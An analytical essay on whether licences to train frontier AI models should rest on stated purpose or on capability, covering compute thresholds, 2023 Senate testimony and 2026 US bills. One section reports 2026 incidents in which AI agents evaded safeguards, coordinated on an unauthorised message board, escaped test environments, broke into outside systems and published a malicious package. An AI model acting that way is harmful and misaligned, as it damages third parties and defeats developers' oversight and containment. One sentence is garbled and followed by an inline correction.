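# Licensing the training of frontier AI models: by stated purpose or by capability

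## What a training licence is, and the two ways to base one

A training licence is permission that a developer would have to obtain from a public authority before training a very capable artificial intelligence (AI) model. Drug makers, airlines, banks and power stations already work under broadly similar permissions. Training licences for AI are still only a proposal in the United States. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a bill that would in effect require one for work on "advanced" AI.

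The drafters of such a law must decide what the authority should assess. A purpose-based licence depends on what the applicant says the model is for, such as medical research or advertising. A capability-based licence depends on what the finished model can do, or what the authority expects it to be able to do, whatever the applicant intends. The licences cover frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models about as capable as the most capable in existence.

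### What a training run produces

A frontier AI model is a huge set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes training as a loop in which the model processes data and its parameters change in response.

Training usually begins with pretraining, in which the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The computer compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. It repeats this process through an enormous body of text and computer code. Reinforcement learning follows. The model attempts tasks, people or an automatic check score the attempts, and the computer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For a programming task, the check may simply run the code to see if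 it works. A training run is the whole computation, including both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

Pretraining has no particular subject, so it produces a general-purpose model. A model that gets better at predicting the next word of chemistry textbooks, court judgments and computer programs picks up some chemistry, law and programming. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) contrasts such models with narrower ones, like the systems that recommend videos. A medical assistant, a sales assistant and a propagandist's assistant can all be built from the same model. Skill at copywriting, for example, is as useful for a disinformation campaign as for an office memo. Lawyers and arms-control specialists use the term "dual use" for things that serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Anderljung and colleagues add that, with AI models, how harmful an action is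 may depend almost entirely on "context that is not visible during model development".

Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The law review article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likens the total to the distance a car has travelled; the car's speed would then correspond to FLOP per second, which describes the chip and not the run. Heim and Koessler give a worked case. An Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of a few years ago, performs at best 312 trillion operations per second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one chip running flat out for a week performs

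312 × 10¹² × 604,800 ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

Ten thousand such chips would take a little over five weeks to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount of training compute above which EU law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk".

FLOP are useful to a regulator because they give some indication of what a model will be like before it exists. A model's prediction errors fall fairly smoothly as computation, data and the number of parameters grow, a pattern described by what researchers call scaling laws. Practical abilities grow too, but much less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, could do almost no arithmetic until about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when scores jumped well above chance. The amount of computation is therefore a rough stand-in for capability, and a rule that relies on it belongs on the capability side of the argument. Such a rule needs a compute threshold,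 an amount of training computation above which it applies. A capability threshold is more direct, because the rule applies above a tested or predicted level of dangerous ability. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, regard thresholds in general as often imperfect but necessary.

Heim and Koessler's advice that regulators count only the computation used in pretraining is now dated. They gave it partly because later stages typically used about 1 per cent as much computation as pretraining, and at most about 14 per cent in the cases they knew, excluding a small robotics model. Developers have since put much more into those later stages. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a near doubling in the pace of improvement to April 2024, and notes that this roughly coincides with a growing focus on reinforcement learning at the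 leading laboratories. The timing does not prove that one caused the other, but Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of that year's international scientific review, also reports that developers increasingly seek improvements after pretraining. A licence that covered only pretraining would leave out a good part of what makes a current model capable.

### Licences and weaker duties

A training licence is permission that a developer must get from an authority before starting a training run. Registration and notification rules are weaker. Under a registration rule, a developer enters its name and its model on an official list. Under a notification rule, it tells the authority that it plans a large run or has finished one. In both cases the developer may carry on without waiting for an answer. Release approval is as strict as a training licence but comes later. A developer needs it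 before offering a finished model to others, when the model is already on the developer's computers.

Anderljung and colleagues treat the licence as the most preventive of several tools. Voluntary certification encourages good behaviour, and a supervisor with the power to fine punishes bad behaviour afterwards, whereas a developer must obtain a licence beforehand. They found that other fields require permission to develop a product less often than permission to sell it, but they cite two American precedents. The builder of an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate even to test it, and most people who possess certain very dangerous germs or toxins must register, pass a security assessment and allow inspections.

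A licence can attach to an organisation or to an activity. A driving licence belongs to the driver, while planning permission covers one building project. A training licence is closer to planning permission, so a company that holds one for this year's model would have to apply again for next year's.

### Trigger, ground and condition

A licensing law has to choose between purpose and capability at three separate points. The trigger is the fact that decides who must apply. The ground is the fact that decides whether the authority grants the licence. A condition is a duty the holder must meet afterwards.

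Driving law uses both capability and purpose as triggers, grounds and conditions for a licence. In much of Europe, a motorcycle requires a licence but a bicycle with a weak electric motor doesn't, so the trigger is the machine's power. In many cities, a driver who wants to carry paying passengers needs a further licence for the same car on the same roads, and the trigger is purpose. The usual ground for granting a licence is ability, and the examiner passes candidates who can drive safely without asking where they plan to go. But several US states will give a restricted licence to someone who has lost the ordinary one if that person can show a need to drive to work or school. Conditions can also limit either capability or purpose. A young European rider's licence may cover only motorcycles below a certain engine power, while the restricted American licence covers only the trips that justified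 it. A police officer can check engine power in the vehicle's papers, but mostly has to take the driver's word for where the car is going.

For AI training the possibilities look like this:

| Point in the law | Purpose version | Capability version |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A developer must apply if it intends the model for a listed field, such as policing | A developer must apply if the run will exceed a compute threshold |
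| Ground | The authority grants the licence if the declared purpose promises enough public benefit | The authority grants the licence if the developer's safeguards match the abilities it expects the model to have |
| Condition | The holder may use the model only for the declared purpose | The holder must pause the run if a test shows that the model has passed a capability threshold |

A drafter can pick from different columns in different rows of the table. Heim and Koessler, for example, want to use computation only as a first filter and capability tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. Unlike the capability column, the purpose condition also creates the problem of change of use, where someone uses a model for a purpose other than the one the authority licensed.

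The row matters as much as the column because it changes which description of its plans helps a developer. If a policing purpose triggers the licence requirement, a developer can avoid it by calling its model general. But if medical benefit is the ground for granting a licence, the developer does better to call its model medical.

### The proposals of 2023

The idea of licensing frontier models reached a wide public on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. He proposed an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can revoke the licence (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Senator Jon Ossoff asked how a law would define what it covered. Altman answered that the easiest threshold would be an amount of computation, which would have to change as methods became more efficient. He preferred capability thresholds, which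 he thought would be harder to write but more accurate, and gave two offhand examples: a model that can manipulate what people do or believe, and a model that can help to create novel biological agents. He told another senator that he wanted the scheme for much more powerful future systems, not for what models could do at the time. None of these answers made licensing depend on what a developer wanted its model for.

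The two other witnesses leaned towards regulating by purpose. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. When Senator Lindsey Graham pressed her on whether anyone should need a licence to produce AI tools, she answered, "some of them potentially, yes". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, used drug regulation as his model and wanted applicants to show that benefits outweigh harms.

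*Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and colleagues, followed in July. They came from universities and think tanks, and also from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The company affiliations matter because Marcus had warned the senators about rules so burdensome that only the big players could meet them, a danger the paper acknowledges. Anderljung and colleagues define frontier AI by the dangerous capabilities a model *could* have, and suggest a very large amount of computation as a first way to find such models. Although they are known as licensing advocates, they think licensing suits only the highest-risk activities and could have been excessive for the models of 2023.

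In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a one-page framework for a law that mixed the two tests. According to AGORA's archive copy, *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), the licensing rules would cover companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, and companies that develop models for "high-risk situations", such as facial recognition. GPT-4 is covered because of what it can do, and facial recognition because of what people do with it. Once covered, both kinds of company would have to maintain the same programmes for risk management, pre-release testing, data governance and incident reporting, and nothing in the text requires the oversight body to consider a model's purpose. The framework also uses both "register" and "license" without specifying whether a developer must wait for a decision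 before training a model, which a statute would have to settle.

### The case for purpose

A regulator will approve a cancer drug with side effects that would be unacceptable in a headache pill, because treating cancer is worth more risk. Marcus had this sort of judgement in mind when he said an applicant should have to explain "why the benefits outweigh the harms". He was speaking mainly of review before wide release, but the same reasoning applies to training. An authority that looks only at capability can assess the risk but not the benefit, so it must give the same answer to two equally capable models even if one developer is working on malaria and the other on better-targeted advertising.

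Purpose also helps when an authority cannot or does not want to license every applicant. A country might allow only a few training runs at a new level of capability, because it wants to go slowly or is short of electricity, and would then have to choose among applicants. An auction favours the richest developer and a queue favours the quickest, while choosing by public benefit at least gives the authority a reason it can defend in public. Safety research is a good candidate for priority. Anderljung and colleagues worry that regulation could hinder work on making AI reliable and safe, and so worsen the problem it was meant to solve. Licensing by purpose would let the authority treat that work more leniently.

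Montgomery argues that AI is a tool and that tools serve different purposes. That is a good reason to have special rules for a hospital or a police force that uses AI, but it supports a purpose-based *training* licence only if knowing the purpose at the time of training helps the authority anticipate later uses. For narrow models it often does. Anderljung and colleagues leave such models out of their scheme, including one built to make compounds more toxic, because the harm is intended or at least foreseeable and more targeted laws can deal with it. But even a narrow model can be used for something other than its original purpose. Anderljung and colleagues also describe how researchers set a drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules it could find. It produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons.

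### The case for capability

A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon can do so for anyone who obtains it, whatever purpose the developer stated on its licence application. Early in 2023, Meta let researchers apply for the parameters of its language model LLaMa. Anderljung and colleagues report that within a week people had posted them on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms. Meta may have described the model's purpose truthfully, but that did not limit what strangers could do with it.

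Senator Mazie Hirono put a simpler version to Montgomery at the 2023 hearing. People can ask the same AI tool for a funny joke or for something that amounts to election fraud, and she did not see how rules based on use would tell the two apart. Senator Cory Booker objected that nobody yet knows what all the highest-risk uses are. Anderljung and colleagues go further, arguing that dangerous abilities can appear without the developer expecting or even noticing them, and that users go on finding new ones after release. Because a stated purpose covers only what somebody has thought of, an honest applicant with an admirable project can still end up with a model that is good at breaking into computer systems, and a purpose-based authority would have had no reason to check for that ability.

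This seems to me-free of any need to assume bad faith, which is a large part of its appeal.

 (That sentence came out garbled and should read: The argument does not need to assume bad faith, which is a large part of its appeal.)

However, the same capability can have both harmful and beneficial uses. The ability to find flaws in software helps people who repair them as well as people who exploit them, and Anderljung and colleagues allow that it could help defenders more. An authority that licenses by capability cannot tell a defender's model from an attacker's by ability alone, so it has to rely on safeguards: who can access the model, how well the developer secures it, and what it refuses to do.

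A developer applies for a training licence before the model exists, so the authority has no model to test, only a planned number of FLOP and a forecast. Both kinds of licence therefore rest on a statement about the future. A licence based on purpose relies on what the developer intends, and one based on capability relies on a forecast of what the model will be able to do. The developer can change its intentions quickly, without leaving any trace in the model. The forecast may well be wrong, but the authority can start to check it once the run is under way.

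## Choosing the stage: permission to train or permission to release

A legislator who wants to license frontier models must decide whether developers need permission before training a model or before releasing it. After training and before release, only the developer can use the model. The choice depends largely on how much damage a model can do during that period and how much an authority can learn about a model before it is trained.

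### Harm before release

In July 2026 OpenAI agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other developers. The agents got around their safeguards and coordinated through an unauthorised message board, according to a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*. Representative Erin Houchin complained that week, in a release from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, that a leading AI system "broke out of its own developer's testing environment".

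Anthropic disclosed four similar cases between July and September. Its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), explains that testers told Claude models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. The models broke into real systems outside the company, and one, Claude Mythos 5, put a malicious package into a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but judged that the models had acted recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

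These cases count against a law that acts only at release, since the victims needed protection while the developers were still testing. Release approval is also awkward because the authority needs tests of dangerous abilities before it can decide, and in these cases the damage happened during tests.

But a training licence would not have prevented the break-ins by itself. An official who approved a training plan would hardly have spotted a network setting misconfigured months later. The cases support a narrower duty to contain the model, which already applies when testing begins. Representative Suhas Subramanyam drew roughly that lesson in August, when he pushed to add containment rules to a House bill that dealt mainly with transparency and audits (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Lawmakers could make such a duty a condition of a training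 licence or impose it through an ordinary statute that requires no permission.

Theft gives a stronger reason to act early. A model's parameters are a file, and a thief who copies it doesn't need the developer's release approval. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists unauthorised access and exfiltration (copying data out) first among its critical safety incidents, but reporting a theft doesn't undo it. An authority that wants to judge a developer's security before there is anything to steal has to do so before the training run, and a developer with poor security may need months to improve it.

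Developers also use their own models to write code and, increasingly, to do AI research. A law that applied only at release would not cover this use, and would even reward a company for keeping its most capable model to itself. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to Senate leaders asking for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally".

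### What an authority gains by waiting

Evaluators can test a finished model by asking it to find flaws in software or to help with a dangerous experiment. An authority that relies on a forecast instead may refuse a harmless model or approve a dangerous one.

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's 2023 framework left the timing unclear, but their 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would apply at the later stage, before release. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers above a compute threshold would have to submit their models to a Department of Energy testing programme before putting them on the market. The bill as introduced in the Senate presents the programme partly as a way to give Congress data for later regulation. A law that stopped dangerous models before training would yield much less of this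 data, because there would be no such models to test.

But testing takes staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one proposed framework, warns that a release requirement binds only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. The commentary also points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so the government could run the tests itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. That seems right with so few developers, but government testing would become harder if many more companies could train such models.

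An authority will probably face more pressure to approve a release than a training plan, because refusing a release destroys much more value. By the time a model is ready for release, its developer has paid for the training run, and customers and investors may be expecting a launch.

The stage also affects how useful a declared purpose is. At release, the authority can compare the declaration with what the model does. Before training, it has little other evidence and may give the declaration too much weight.

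### The law in December 2026

None of the main laws on frontier models requires a licence to train. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus around safety frameworks, in which developers publish how they will manage severe risks. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have all built their laws on such frameworks, transparency and incident reporting.

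| Instrument | Trigger | Stage | Permission or notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP of training computation creates a presumption of systemic risk | Notice can fall due during training; the main duties attach to models on the EU market | Notice, with power to restrict or withdraw a model |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, with heavier duties for developers with large revenues | Published framework, a report at release, incident reports | Notice and publication |
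| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Safety framework and incident reports | Notice and publication |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers of the most powerful models | Safety framework and incident reports | Notice and publication |
| China, Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | Offering the public a service able to shape opinion or mobilise people | Before public launch | Security assessment and filing, which works in practice as approval |

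The EU Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that a run will reach it. The Commission may hear about a model before training has finished, but the developer doesn't have to wait for a reply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it may not help against a model escaping from a test.

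California's law goes a little further into the period before release. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, a press release from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, lists the law's central duties as publishing safety and security protocols, reporting the most critical incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from *internal* use. Officials therefore learn something about models the public has never seen, but they have no power to approve them.

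China comes closest to requiring permission. Unlike the American and European triggers, its trigger depends on who will receive the service and what influence the service could have, with no threshold for computation. The measures do not cover organisations that develop models without offering them to the Chinese public. A developer can therefore train a very capable model without applying, but has to go through the process to offer even a weaker chatbot to the general public. This is closer to regulating use than capability, and it takes effect at launch.

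### How Washington came to approve releases

The US government gained something like release approval in the summer of 2026 without a statute. In April, Anthropic had announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. President Trump's executive order on AI, signed on 2 June, disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models. It called instead for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

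On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model. Governments normally use export controls to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign buyers, but these removed both models from public access. According to Lawfare, the models returned on 1 July.

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 at the time. On 26 June it announced that, at the government's request, it would first release the model to a "small group of trusted partners", whose participation it had disclosed to officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned open access. On 8 July, twelve days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and has not published it.

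*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes these steps together as a de facto licensing regime. One order against Anthropic and one request to OpenAI are thin evidence of a regime. Still, OpenAI received its request within two weeks of the order against Anthropic, so it had good reason to treat the request as a requirement. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

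The June and July interventions all concerned finished models, and they worked because Anthropic and OpenAI ran those models on computers they controlled. Officials could not have recalled a model whose parameters were already on thousands of other people's machines. It is harder to establish whether officials judged the models by capability or by stated purpose. Hacking ability prompted the concern about Mythos, which looks like a capability test. But because the framework is unpublished, an applicant cannot know what standard it must meet or whether its plans for the model count. The secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect.

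### The bills before Congress

The Ban Superintelligence Act, H.R. 10538, is the only one of the main bills that would require something like a training licence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled it in September. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill would ban such systems and pause the development of "advanced" AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules in place. Wilkins reports that the department's secretary would set the threshold for "advanced", which could change with the technology, and would have complete access to developers' digital and physical infrastructure. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years.

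It is less clear how strict the first stage would be. Wilkins describes a permit to work on advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes developers submitting plans before development and then getting final approval before public deployment. Submitting a plan only gives the department notice, but if the department had to accept the plan before work began, the bill would require a training licence and then a release approval. A drafter who borrows from the bill should specify whether the department must accept the plan.

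The other serious proposals would apply at a later stage. Hashim and colleagues compare the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, with two House proposals, the draft SAFE AI Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico obtained in October.

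| Proposal | When the developer must wait | Who tests | Ground for stopping a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Superintelligence Act | Before release, and apparently before development | A new federal department | Superintelligence, or listed dangerous abilities |
| MONITOR Act | Before release | Independent organisations | Danger that evaluation reveals |
| SAFE AI Act draft | For tests before internal use and before release | Government evaluators inside the company | Failure to meet federal standards, or unacceptable danger |
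| FRONTIER Act, revised | No routine approval | Independent organisations | Danger, without binding federal safety standards |
| Anthropic's draft | No routine approval | Evaluators who certify themselves | Imminent risk of very large harm, which the government must prove in court |

MONITOR comes closest to giving the administration's present practice a legal basis, since a developer would need approval before release. SAFE moves the tests earlier, to before a company starts using the model internally. It would also let CAISI require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. Computation is an obvious input, so these limits could restrain training runs without licensing each one. Hashim and colleagues think SAFE would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

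A disadvantage of SAFE is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once. These orders would be for serious and immediate danger, and violations of the act would carry civil penalties (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Two other proposals from the summer also relied on a power to intervene. A House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026), and a Senate draft adds a duty of care for AI companies (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

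FRONTIER began in July as H.R. 9925, a bill about what developers must disclose. Under the tiers described in the essay *Congress moves at tech pace*, any developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to provide transparency and incident reports. A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months would also have to register, publish a safety framework and pay for an annual independent audit. The bill also included an emergency power, and the revised version still lets the government block a model.

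Anthropic's draft would make blocking a model much harder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could stop a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would weigh the harm a block would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not require the court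 to weigh the harm of not blocking the model.

Court review has some merit. The government took Anthropic's models off the market in June under a power that Congress had not written for that purpose, and independent review would help protect against a repeat. But a court that hears a full case before it blocks anything is poorly suited to an imminent danger. A drafter could have the order take effect first and the review follow quickly. Hashim also credits the draft with good provisions on company security and ways to handle containment failures. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic said it would revise the text after the criticism.

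The choice of stage also affects what states can do. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a House draft from June, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden for three years state laws that specifically regulate model development, but left states free to regulate deployment. Under such a rule, a state could still regulate release but could not license training. MONITOR, SAFE and the revised FRONTIER would leave stronger state laws in place.

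Of these designs, testing before internal use best addresses the problem of evidence, because the model exists by then and most of the harm from everyday use has not yet happened. But a model could still escape or be stolen during training or the first tests. Requiring developers to contain and secure the model from the start of training would cover much of that risk without a licence. The case for a licence is strongest where the authority should be able to refuse permission altogether, for instance because a developer cannot show that it could safely hold, or even test, the model it expects to produce.

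### Whether any bill asks for a purpose

As described in the sponsors' summaries and press accounts, none of the five proposals requires a developer to declare a social purpose or lets the authority grant or refuse permission on that basis. Those accounts are shorter than the bills and may omit a minor clause about purpose, but they are unlikely to leave out a public-benefit test, because it would be a central feature.

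The grounds they do describe concern abilities and harms. The Ban Superintelligence Act would prohibit superintelligence and also systems with "precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists these as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify the system's own functions. When Casar presented the bill, he praised medical breakthroughs and said that it would not pause all AI systems. He did not describe an exemption for medical developers whose models would fall under the ban.

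The July text of FRONTIER has one exception that resembles a purpose test. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so the same harmful ability could count differently depending on who uses it and with what legal authority. The exception applies to the government as a user and gives no advantage to a private developer with a worthy project.

A model's purpose could most easily become part of licensing through the plans that developers would submit under the Ban Superintelligence Act. The new department would write the rules for those plans and could ask developers what each model is for. It could refuse a plan because of that purpose only if Congress gave it the power to do so.

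## Setting the technical threshold that decides who must apply

The EU and California both use training compute to decide which models their laws cover, and the obvious trigger for a training licence is the same kind of threshold. A developer can work out in advance whether it will cross one. But it is hard to choose a number that will still cover the right models a year or two later.

### From parameters to FLOP

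A developer that is planning a run has already decided roughly how large the model will be and how much text it will process. Those two numbers are enough for an estimate. For each token, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction, then about four more operations per parameter to work out how the parameters should change. That makes six in all:

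training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Only the active parameters count. Many frontier models consist of separate blocks, a few of which process any given token, so a model with two trillion parameters might use 400 billion at a time. If that model trains on 20 trillion tokens, the total is

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A training run of about 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations is nearly five times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and a little under half of California's 10²⁶. An Nvidia H100 chip sustains about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice, so the run needs about 33 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $67 million.

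If training methods improved enough in a year that the same capability needed only a sixth of the computation, another developer could build an equally capable model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for about $11 million. That training run would fall below the EU threshold.

Sixfold a year is an assumption, and estimates of the real rate differ enormously because researchers measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts gains in the core learning algorithm at only about 30 per cent a year since 2018, but counts other advances separately, such as methods for handling longer texts. *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* looks at how cheaply later developers match an existing model, and arrives at sixtyfold. A commenter objects that the high figure leans on models like Grok 3, whose developers probably used a great deal of computation to make up for inefficient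 methods. The example run ages very differently at each rate:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP for the same capability a year later | Time until it falls below 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | About 6 years |
| 6 times | 8 × 10²⁴ | About 10 months |
| 60 times | 8 × 10²³ | Under 5 months |

At the slowest rate, a legislature could revisit the threshold every few years, but at the other two rates it could be out of date before the statute took effect.

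### Why legislators chose computation

Epoch AI, in an article written with contributors from Google DeepMind, gives three practical reasons for using computation: developers decide roughly how much to use before training begins, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and it is easier to compare between companies than most alternatives. A developer could also avoid a trigger based on purpose by describing its project differently, but doing so wouldn't change the amount of computation.

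The link to cost is also useful because developers don't spend $67 million on chips by accident. Most universities and small firms never spend close to that much, so a compute threshold does not cover them, and they need no special exemption.

When the EU drafted its AI Act, the amount of computation used to train a model was a fairly good guide to its capability. According to Epoch AI, pretraining then accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of training computation, and more computation reliably meant a bigger model trained on more data. Reinforcement learning has since weakened that relationship, as have two techniques that the people who set the early thresholds hardly considered.

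### What the total leaves out

OpenAI's o1 model is probably GPT-4o with further training in reasoning, although OpenAI has not confirmed this. GPT-4o scored 48 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and o1 scored 77. On the hardest level of a standard mathematics test, the score rose from 50 to 95 per cent. Part of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer before it answered. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training took less than a tenth of the computation used to pretrain GPT-4o, and that the same amount of additional pretraining would have made almost no difference. The evidence for DeepSeek's R1-Zero is clearer because DeepSeek published more about it. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 per cent during reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much computation as pretraining.

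A law can easily add reinforcement learning to the total, but a FLOP of it then counts the same as a FLOP of pretraining, even where it contributed far more to the model's capability. Another round of reinforcement learning on last year's model may also use little computation. Unless the law adds the computation that went into the original model, a developer could improve a frontier model repeatedly without reaching the threshold.

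Distillation causes a similar problem. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher", and the student learns much faster than it would from ordinary text. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the computation. If a modern teacher took 10²⁶ FLOP and the same ratio held, its student would need 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the EU threshold. That ratio comes from a small 2019 model and may not hold at the frontier. But distillation is now common, and Meta distilled two of its Llama 4 models from a larger one. A complete count would include the student's training, the teacher's training and the computation used to produce the teacher's outputs. Epoch AI reports that most current policies count only the student's training.

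When developers train a model on text written by other models, regulators must also decide whether the computation used to generate that text counts toward the threshold. The EU AI Act counts it, whereas President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, did not. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, generating the text took about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget.

Computation that a model uses while answering is harder to deal with. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so the model in the example needs 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, or 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for a 500-token answer. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes about a hundred times as much computation and may be much better, but the training total stays the same. Tools also help, as when Anthropic's Claude Code gives a model access to files and programs. Before training,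 neither the developer nor the authority knows how much computation or which tools users will later give the model. No training threshold can cover this properly, so the authority would have to deal with it through conditions on how the developer offers the model.

Like Heim and Koessler, Epoch AI would use computation only to identify models that deserve scrutiny. But it adds that even this use may become unreliable as the counted computation accounts for less of a model's ability.

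### Anthropic's disclosure

In December 2026 there was good evidence that this had begun to happen. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

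So most of the year's models from Anthropic, one of the leading developers, fall below California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs, which many people took to mark the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on McCandlish's statement, says that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's computation and that he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He also said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. This is a serious criticism of the threshold, but developers mostly keep their training totals secret, and McCandlish said Anthropic could not see other companies' data.

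Because the statement says "most", Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply to backslashN, Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. He assumes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the first version of Fable 5. This is an outsider's guess, and his earlier guess for the Opus 4 models was too high.

### How many models each line would cover

A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They projected that the total computation available for AI would grow about fourfold a year. They assumed that developers would use 40 per cent of it to train released models, falling to 30 per cent from 2027, and divided that amount among large and small models in the proportions seen between 2017 and 2023.

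| Threshold | Models above it in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

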